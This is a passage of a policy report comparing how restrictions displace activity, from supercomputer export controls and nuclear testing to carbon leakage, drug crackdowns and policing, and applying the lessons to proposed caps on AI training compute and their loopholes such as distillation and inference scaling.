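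Congress responded to these sales, and to similar ones to China, with a law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the sale needed a licence if any of the departments concerned objected within ten days. The notice requirement ended in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. The law also required officials to check the computers after delivery. In January 2002 an official testified to a backlog of about 700 of these inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to control.

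The United States first demanded the 16 IBM machines back, then settled for Russia moving them to a civilian computing centre in Sarov. Russia moved them in the autumn of 1999, nearly three years after they had arrived. That July, President Clinton had announced that civilian buyers in Russia would soon be able to import machines of 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. In 1996, Russia could obtain machines of that speed only illegally.

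### How much computing did weapons work need?

The answer depends on the weapon and on whether its designers can test it. American designers made the first atomic bombs without electronic computers. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 in 1976, and an ordinary desktop computer of 2004 was roughly 40 to 75 times faster. Computers as slow as the Cray-1 were enough while designers could still test. According to an official US estimate from the late 1990s, the three-dimensional simulations they needed after testing ended required at least a million MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The fastest computers that the United States had licensed for China by then ran at about a hundredth of that speed, or 10,000 MTOPS.

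In June 1998 the Department of Energy completed a study of how imported computers could help foreign nuclear weapons programmes. According to GAO's summary, its main finding was that the benefit depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good test data. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers are adequate. India and Pakistan could make better use of faster machines after their 1998 tests, because they now had data to compare with the calculations. Russia would gain less because it had already learned much from testing, although computers could still increase its confidence in its stockpile. The Department of Energy expected China to gain most, "particularly in the event of a ban on all nuclear weapons testing".

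If the study was right, denying computers has little effect on the weakest programmes and only a limited effect on the strongest. It has the most effect on a state like China, which had enough test data to check its codes but too little to rely on its existing knowledge.

Officials disagreed about how much fast computers mattered for military purposes. The Commerce Department, which both licensed exports and promoted trade, argued in 1998 that they were of secondary importance for many military purposes. When GAO asked for its evidence, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study. The Defense Department considered fast computers essential to modern weapons, but no agency had worked out how particular countries would use them for anything except nuclear weapons. In 2000 GAO found that the President's latest report on loosening the limits covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. In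 *Export Controls* (2002), GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis, this time of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had been raising the limits mainly because it could no longer enforce the old ones, without establishing what the faster machines would allow rivals to do.

### China and the move from machines to chips

By 2013 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which its National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel processors. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added the university and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods. The department said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

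Intel could then no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers designed a replacement, and the upgrade was ready in 2017, about two years late. Meanwhile, in June 2016, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest, with almost three times the measured speed of Tianhe-2. It used Chinese-designed processors from a family that China had been developing for years, so the 2015 listing cannot have caused the project, though it probably strengthened the case for funding similar ones.

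The United States listed five more Chinese computing organisations in 2019 and another seven in 2021. Some of them designed chips but did not make them. Phytium, for example, relied on factories in Taiwan, which used American equipment. China now depended on foreign factories, as India had depended on foreign processors in the 1990s, so the US government could still deny it something it needed.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced much broader controls. They restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips, including those used for AI, and of equipment for making advanced chips. They also required a licence for a wide range of goods, including some made abroad with American technology, if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can in theory reach at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second)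 in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres).

That is roughly half a million times the 2002 limit. Because the definition adds up the capacity of the whole system, it also deals with the clustering problem that GAO identified in 2000. But it came late, since outside specialists believe that by 2021 China was already running two machines about ten times as powerful as the new threshold.

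The rule is also hard to enforce against a weapons laboratory, which is a small customer in a very large market and can benefit considerably from a few thousand chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, at Mianyang, had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although it had been on the Entity List since 1997. Many were types that companies sell widely for data centres and personal computers.

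### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls can argue that delay was valuable even if denial was impossible. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that the United States benefits when its adversaries get a technology later and have to spend more money and effort on it. There is some evidence that this happened. In 1998 US companies dominated world sales of fast computers, and Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that buyers in Russia, China and India could not freely get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers. Estimates put Russia three to ten years behind the West in developing its own machines.

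By the middle of the next decade the controls had little visible effect. In the 2005 fiscal year the Department of Commerce approved 13 licences for computers, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, and denied none to countries in the third tier. The controls may have deterred some buyers from applying, but by then most could get what they needed without a licence.

A delay in getting faster computers hinders some weapons calculations more than others. If computers double in speed every two years, a laboratory that is three years behind has machines about 2.8 times slower. It can often make up for this by letting a calculation run for nearly three days instead of one, or by using a coarser grid. The delay does more harm when a problem is too large for the computer's memory, or when designers need to run thousands of versions of the same calculation.

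The effect of delaying the substitute also depends on how long the ban lasts. Suppose that simulation would cancel 75% of a test ban's effect, and that export controls prevent a country from using it for the first three years. Over a 30-year ban, the average displacement rate would fall only from 75% to 67.5%, because simulation would be available for 27 of the 30 years. During a three-year moratorium, like the one that began in 1958, the same controls would reduce the rate to zero.

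## How much does restricting one activity push it elsewhere in other fields?

The 75% in that example was invented, but researchers in some other fields can get closer to a real figure. When a rule covers some countries, streets or drugs and leaves out similar ones, they can estimate how much of the activity moved by comparing the two groups. The displacement rate can be negative, if a restriction also reduces the activity in places it does not cover, or above 1, if the substitutes do more harm than the restriction prevents.

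### Carbon emissions

Governments that charge industry for emitting carbon dioxide reduce emissions at home, but some production may move abroad and cause emissions there. Economists call this carbon leakage. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, define the leakage rate as:

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the regulated countries ÷ reduction inside them

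The leakage rate is the displacement rate measured in tonnes of emissions. If European factories cut their emissions by 100 tonnes and factories elsewhere emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes.

Customers may switch to cheaper goods from countries without a carbon price, or companies may build their next factory there. Regulated countries also buy less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Leakage can be negative if the carbon price leads to cleaner technology that spreads abroad.

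Many of the estimates come from economic models. Branger and Quirion combined 310 of them, from 25 studies dating from 2004 to 2012. Most fell between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the models included a border charge on the carbon content of imports, the typical range was −5% to 15% and the mean was 6%. Branger and Quirion point out that the models' results may be more similar than they should be, because modellers can see one another's results and adjust their own settings.

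Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a higher mean leakage of 27% in a different set of 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8% to 90%. They think the average is higher partly because some of these studies cover only energy or a single heavy industry. Leakage fell by about five percentage points for every additional tenth of world emissions the rules covered. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

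Other researchers have studied what happened after carbon markets opened. Companies in these markets need a permit for each tonne they emit. The EU's market dates from 2005, and California, a group of north-eastern US states and several Chinese cities and provinces have their own. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of these markets.

| What the studies measured | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
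|---|---|---|
| International trade | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Shifts to a company's own unregulated sites | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These figures are not leakage rates, and the studies behind them use different units, so comparing their sizes across rows is not very useful. It is more useful to check whether each interval includes zero, and only the interval for investment excludes it. New factories take years to build, so investment that moves abroad today may not affect emissions until long after a study ends.

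The results also vary widely between markets. Companies in the Chinese pilot schemes moved emissions to unregulated sister firms even though permits averaged only $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well, an effect called negative leakage. Modelling studies in the same review found that carbon markets with a size threshold push production towards unregulated, more polluting firms in the same industry.

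For the EU, the main dispute is between two studies of multinational companies, which can move production most easily because they already have sites in several countries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues studied 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, 261 of them subject to the EU carbon market. They found no evidence that emissions had moved out of Europe, even within energy-intensive companies, and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. But Europe was then giving vulnerable industries many of their permits free, so the restriction they studied was weak.

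Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, did find leakage in a study of more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French companies' African sites rose about 2.4% more than around German companies' sites. Across all the companies, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in exposure to European carbon prices raised emissions at African sites by just over 2%. The effect was larger in countries with weaker environmental rules.

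Both studies have weak data on emissions. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed in a survey, and Känzig and colleagues suspect underreporting. Känzig and colleagues had no measurements from the African sites, so they used maps of emissions in the surrounding area. Their 2% is also not a leakage rate, because the increase in Africa could be a tiny fraction of what the same companies cut in Europe. They found no significant change in worldwide emissions among companies that reported them. Taken literally, this would mean that increases elsewhere fully offset those companies' cuts in Europe, but noisy data could produce the same result.

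Two OECD working papers estimate leakage rates from observed trade. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covered 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Their median rate was about 3%, but their average was 14% because a minority of cases, such as basic metals and small open economies, had much higher rates. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* gives a rough figure of 13% for cement and steel plants. These averages are close to Branger and Quirion's 14%, so 10–15% is a reasonable estimate for leakage through trade. This estimate leaves out most of the effect of investment moving abroad, and it comes largely from years when carbon prices were low.

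### Europe's border charge

The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making iron, steel, aluminium and some other goods. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), the charge has applied since January 2026 and will gradually replace free permits until it takes full effect in 2034. Importers pay by buying certificates priced to match EU permits. ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, reports that certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how much leakage the charge prevents.

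Companies can already avoid part of the charge. A foreign manufacturer can turn steel into a simple finished product that isn't covered and export that instead. A country can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest at home. Only 0.8% of China's flat steel goes to the EU in forms subject to the charge. Neder estimates that China's exporters would owe €1,385 million a year by 2034 if their goods had average Chinese emissions, but only €303 million if China reserved its cleanest products for Europe. If those products came from plants that would have run anyway, the bill would fall by more than three-quarters without any cut in emissions.

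At the start of December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 further products from 2028. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, adds that the deal, which still needs formal adoption, strengthens the European Commission's powers against selective exporting of this kind. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warns in *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does* that covering finished goods could turn a measure against leakage into protection for European industry. Even a wider charge would leave a gap for exports. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency, points out that European producers will pay for carbon on goods they sell abroad, where their competitors may pay nothing.

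### Illegal drugs

Drug-policy experts call displacement the "balloon effect", because pressure in one place makes the problem reappear in another. Their standard example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. In the second half of the 1990s, cultivation fell by more than half in Peru and Bolivia and roughly tripled in Colombia, and the total area in the three countries hardly changed. These figures are consistent with full displacement, but they do not show how much of Colombia's increase was a response to the crackdowns elsewhere.

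Within Colombia, Davalos and Morales (2023) found evidence of the opposite. They used annual data from 1,116 municipalities to test whether spraying coca from the air pushed growers into neighbouring municipalities. On average, coca growing fell in the neighbouring municipalities too, so the local displacement rate was negative, possibly because growers there expected to be sprayed next. However, comparing neighbours can miss growers who move to a distant part of the country or across a border, and the change in the 1990s was on that larger scale.

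Traffickers can move more easily than farmers. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) studied the crackdown led by Mexico's conservative PAN party after 2006. Towns that elect PAN mayors may differ from other towns in many ways, so Dell compared towns where the PAN candidate narrowly won with towns where the candidate narrowly lost. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow wins, apparently because rival gangs tried to take over from traffickers whom the crackdown had weakened.

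Dell modelled the road network to find out where the drugs went, assuming that traffickers choose the cheapest route to the US border. A PAN victory makes a town more expensive to pass through, so the model predicts which other towns will get the traffic. Violence rose along those routes. This is good evidence that traffic moved, but it does not give a displacement rate, because nobody knows how much of the total flow the crackdown stopped.

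In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject, and some people switched to heroin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Misuse fell most where it had been highest, but heroin deaths in those states immediately rose much more than elsewhere. There was less evidence that total opioid deaths fell. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated about one additional heroin death for each opioid death prevented, a displacement rate of about 1.

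The rate can be this high even if most people do not switch, because heroin is more dangerous. As a hypothetical example, if heroin were three times as deadly per user, the benefit would disappear once a third of OxyContin users had switched to it.

Over a longer period the result looks worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the change helped illegal drug markets grow and raised the overall overdose rate, so the displacement rate was above 1. But the longer the period, the harder it is to separate the new pill's effect from that of illegal fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that was spreading at the same time. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the change might still be beneficial eventually, if fewer people start misusing painkillers. The studies of deaths mostly cover people who were already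 misusing them.

### Crime and policing

Many police forces concentrate patrols on the few streets where much of a city's crime happens. According to the review *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, this can push some crime elsewhere, but rarely all of it. Crime sometimes also decreases on nearby streets without extra patrols, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know exactly where the patrols end, or may not think another street is worth the trouble.

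Small trials can easily miss displacement, however. Suppose police double their patrols on 100 streets and prevent two robberies on each, or 200 in all. If 150 of those robberies move to 1,000 nearby streets, each of those streets gets an average of 0.15 more. That increase would be too small to notice on any one street, even though the displacement rate is 75%.

An experiment in Bogotá was large enough to look for such small changes. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services such as clean-ups, both, or neither. Most streets were close to several others in the experiment, so their results were not independent and standard formulas would have understated the uncertainty. The researchers instead compared the actual results with those they would expect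 from many other random assignments of the same streets.

In 2017, researchers studying policing and municipal services in Bogotá reported that the effects on surrounding streets outweighed the direct benefits. Their later version, *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (2019), is more cautious and describes the direct effects as modest and imprecisely estimated. Crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a citywide fall in crime of more than 2–3%. They also found signs of a 5% citywide fall in homicide and rape. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, adds in its summary, *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, that crime on the targeted streets fell only where the city combined policing with municipal services.

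Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who plans for profit will look for another street, while a person who attacks someone in anger usually will not. This is plausible, but a similar experiment in Medellín does not fit it well. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* reports that extra policing there reduced car thefts by about 11% across the city, and the researchers found no displacement. Car theft is usually planned, so motive alone cannot explain the difference between the two cities.

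### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and in 1992 governments added limits on HCFCs too. Industry then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

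In 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, fast enough to double in five to seven years. *The Kigali Amendment*, a briefing from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), attributes most of this growth to the need to replace CFCs and HCFCs and to the spread of cooling appliances. That October, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to extend the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Under the amendment, which came into force in January 2019, countries will cut HFCs by more than 80% over 30 years, with rich countries starting first. UNEP expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

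No study can compare this with a world that had no protocol, so the displacement rate is again a judgement, and it depends on the aim. The rate was low for protecting ozone, because each new substitute did less damage than the last. Phasing out CFCs also happened to help the climate, because they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs cancelled part of that benefit, but switching to them was still better for the climate than continuing with CFCs.

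Three things made it easier to extend the protocol. The parties already met every year and had a procedure for adding substances. Few companies made the gases, and many of them could also sell the replacements. By 2016, alternatives to HFCs existed for many uses, though not all. Even so, HFCs came under control 29 years after the original agreement.

### What raises or lowers displacement

Five conditions account for much of the variation between these cases.

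| Condition | Case with more displacement | Case with less displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand persists after the restriction | Many people who misused OxyContin still wanted an opioid | A violent quarrel that patrols prevent may never happen elsewhere |
| The substitute is cheap and good | Heroin was easy to buy and had a similar effect | Foreign steel costs more to transport and may not meet a buyer's needs |
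| The activity can move easily | Traffickers can change roads within days | An existing cement works cannot move |
| The substitute is hard to see | Exporters can send clean steel to Europe and sell dirty steel at home | Satellites can photograph new coca fields |
| Governments cannot widen the rule | Making one painkiller harder to misuse did nothing about heroin | The Montreal Protocol added HCFCs and then HFCs |

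Persistent demand is nearly always necessary for displacement, because without it nobody has a reason to look for a substitute, but it is not sufficient. Europeans kept buying steel after Europe put a price on carbon, yet most estimates of carbon leakage through trade are well below 50%. Demand for opioids also persisted, so the quality and cost of the substitutes probably explain more of the difference between the two cases.

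How much of an activity moves depends partly on how much time has passed. A steel company cannot move a furnace, but it can build the next one in another country, so investment responds more clearly than trade. Electricity generation shifts almost at once. In one model cited by Chen and colleagues, leakage from California's carbon market was 45%, because the state can import power from its neighbours.

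The power to widen a rule is more useful when regulators can see the activity it would cover. Governments could add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol because they knew which companies made them and in what quantities. Heroin was already illegal, so widening the rule to cover it would have achieved nothing. A wider rule also costs more to run and attracts more opponents, as in the European dispute over finished goods.

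The same conditions help explain why the test ban hindered the development of unfamiliar designs more than the maintenance of proven weapons, where simulation was a better substitute for testing.

### Why the averages do not transfer to weapons or AI

A figure such as 14% from carbon leakage can't be applied to a test ban or a cap on training compute, because most of the carbon studies measure responses to small price differences. A company that would pay a few euros more per tonne may not think it worth moving, but it would have to move or close if its government banned its product. Much stricter restrictions could have a higher or lower displacement rate, depending on how many good substitutes remain.

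The averages also come from thousands of companies, streets or municipalities, so unusual cases partly cancel out. Only a handful of governments have nuclear weapons programmes, and a small number of companies train the largest AI models, so a single decision by one of them can change the total. These governments and companies are also powerful enough to bargain over the rules, as the United States did when it made a funded substitute for testing a condition of joining the CTBT.

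Studies of carbon, coca and policing mainly measure how much of the same activity moves to another place. The test ban led laboratories to do something different in the same place, and a compute cap could have both effects. OxyContin and refrigerants are closer comparisons to the test ban because users switched to a different product, and both cases showed considerable displacement by at least one measure. But two cases are too few for an average, and their substitutes already existed or were ready for industry to develop, whereas weapons laboratories needed decades to develop theirs. An eight-month study like the one in Bogotá would have found almost no displacement from explosive testing to three-dimensional simulation.

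The cases researchers can study may also be biased toward visible substitutes. Researchers need data on both the restricted activity and its substitutes, so they learn most about substitutes that show up in public records of trade, deaths or reported crimes. Governments can see those too and have some chance of responding. Secret weapons research and unpublished AI methods leave much less of a record, so displacement into them could be higher than in the measured cases without anyone being able to show it.

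The most serious difference is in how harm adds up. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a climate policy with 14% leakage still delivers 86% of its benefit. But a ban meant to keep anyone from building a particular weapon or AI system fails if even one developer builds it. If ten developers would have built it and the ban stops nine, the displacement rate is only 10%, but the weapon or system still gets built.

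## What would a limit on AI training forbid, and what would it leave open?

No major jurisdiction forbids AI training runs above a certain size. Current laws impose duties on developers who conduct large runs, and bans have only been proposed.

### Legal duties for large runs

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission can change this threshold without full parliamentary approval.

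American state laws start at ten times that level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a similar one in Illinois, which takes effect in 2027.

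The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds can still finish the run and release the model if it meets the duties, so none of them is a cap. President Biden's 2023 executive order didn't cap training either. It required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. Compliance probably costs little compared with a run of this size, so developers' response to these laws will not show how they would react to a cap.

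### The proposed caps

The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Its ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would also outlaw large models already in service.

Scher and colleagues chose the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 2025 but applied it only to new training. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run before it began. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

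The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them openly. Governments could not stop people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. He would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) keeps the design of Scher and colleagues.

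| Training compute (FLOP) | What begins there, or which models used that much |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation under Miotti and Wasil's draft |
| 10²² | Monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues' ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Both drafts' bans on new training |
| 3–5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
| 10²⁵ | EU duties; registration under Aguirre's plan |
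| 10²⁶ | Duties in California and New York |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest runs of 2025, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's ban |

The largest runs of 2025 were thus about 500 times the size Scher and colleagues would allow. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until May 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, above even Aguirre's cap.

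A cap at 10²⁴ would therefore force developers back to much smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap as a margin for better algorithms, which will make models of that size more capable. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set its limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Why limit training compute?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is a rough proxy, since more compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *The role of compute thresholds* adds that officials can check the figure afterwards, and that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The United Nations'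 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power.

Supporters often add that large runs need large facilities, which are hard to hide. Whether this helps depends on where the cap is. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 120,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 such chips, so they should find one that holds 120,000. But 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 230 chips over the same period, which would fit in an ordinary building.

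A low cap therefore can't rely on detection from a distance the way the test ban does. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring inside such facilities to keep working as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

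### Smaller runs, better data and further training

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let developers run as many experiments below 10²² FLOP as they could afford. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as 10,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP each. Developers could use these experiments to compare model designs and training methods, although the draft would separately restrict some of that research.

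They could also improve their data by removing errors and repetition, paying experts to write new material, or having existing models write it. None of this requires a large training run, and better data can make a model more capable with the same amount of compute.

Developers could also train an existing model further, which is called post-training. This includes fine-tuning on examples of a particular task and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful methods more likely. The proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP is about 3% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and 0.02% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning often needs much less compute than the original training, so the limit would allow many useful modifications, but it would forbid large-scale reinforcement learning.

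### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In a common form, the teacher answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the developer discards answers that are visibly wrong. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce the remaining answers. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which contain more information than the chosen word alone.

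Training a student model on a teacher model's answers usually takes much less computation than producing the same abilities from ordinary text, because the answers are more consistent and closer to the task. The student can be small, and its training may stay far below a cap.

However, distillation needs a teacher model. It works well for moving abilities into smaller, cheaper models, but a student rarely becomes better than its teacher across all tasks. A cap on new training would leave existing large models available as teachers but prevent developers from training larger ones. Developers could then use these older models somewhat as weapons laboratories use records of old explosions, and companies with the best unreleased models would have an advantage.

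### Inference scaling

Inference scaling means using more compute on each answer to improve it. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and each token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes 100 times as much compute as replying in 100 tokens. The longer reasoning often makes the model more accurate on mathematics and programming problems, because it can work in steps and correct its mistakes.

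Another method is to let the model try many times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Repeated attempts help most when the right answer is easy to identify, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. They don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

Each 10,000-token answer in this example takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A billion of them would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, but none of it would count as training. The cap would still limit inference scaling indirectly, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and that counts as training.

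Of these caps, only Aguirre's comes with a limit on inference. That limit restricts speed but not duration, so a model running at the maximum speed could use 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as his training cap, in about four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inference scaling could weaken their agreement if governments wait too long to adopt it. *The Closing Window* warns that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it.

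Developers can also use inference to produce training data. They can let a model work for a long time on hard problems, keep the correct solutions and train the model to reach them more quickly. Most of the compute may go into finding the solutions, and a cap that counts only the final training would not include that compute.

### What counts as one training run?

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training. Laws and proposals include more than the final pre-training run, but they differ on how much more.

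Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train a new model and 5 × 10²² to fine-tune it. An older model, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, used 3 × 10²³ to generate some of the training data. The table applies four counting rules to this invented case, each with the 10²⁴ cap.

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total (FLOP) | Below 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimates | Final pre-training run | 8 × 10²³ | Yes |
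| New York | Pre-training and later modifications | 8.5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| EU | These, plus generating the data | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Aguirre | These, plus training the older model | About 10²⁶ | No |

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes as part of the original run. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

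Scher and colleagues set separate limits for pre-training and post-training, and this hypothetical model would stay within both. Their article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each would therefore all fall below the 10²³ limit, though their total would be nine times that limit. Inspectors could still refuse permission, because each round would exceed the monitoring threshold.

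Proposals also differ in how they treat failed experiments. Aguirre leaves out trial models that people discard, while Scher and colleagues' definition of training includes large searches for the best training settings if the searches change a model's parameters. Even if developers never use a discarded model, they can learn a lot from it about how to train the next one.

A limit on AI training is hard to define for much the same reason that zero yield was. A narrow definition leaves substitutes legal, as the CTBT left simulation legal, but a broad one can cover activities that nobody meant to ban. India's wording might have outlawed subcritical experiments. Aguirre's rule could also cover too much. Large AI models now produce much of the text on the web, so a strict reading would add their training compute to that of almost any new model trained on web pages. Aguirre makes an exception for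 text that a person has significantly changed, but no inspector could check this for billions of pages.

Zero yield refers to a physical event, but no comparable event occurs at any particular amount of training compute. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.9 × 10²⁴, so the parties to any limit have to agree beforehand on an accounting rule.

### Limiting a company's compute instead of its runs

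Several proposals from 2026 avoid the problem of defining a run by regulating how a company divides its computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let a company use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. The cap would cover small experiments, data generation and internal inference for that purpose as well as large training runs, so a company could not get around the cap by splitting a large run into small ones. In their illustrative company, the share starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research by a year.

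But an auditor would have to judge the purpose of each computation, as an inspector would have had to do under Indonesia's proposal to ban weapons simulation. Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define. A fixed share of a company's compute also becomes a larger amount whenever the company buys more chips.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid judging purpose. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. It could still use that work to improve its models, but its competitors would see how it did so.

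These plans deliberately move effort into serving customers, a substitute that their designers consider less dangerous. Companies can train on what their models produce for customers, so the substitute is not entirely separate from training. Larsen and Dean therefore list compute used this way separately in their accounts.

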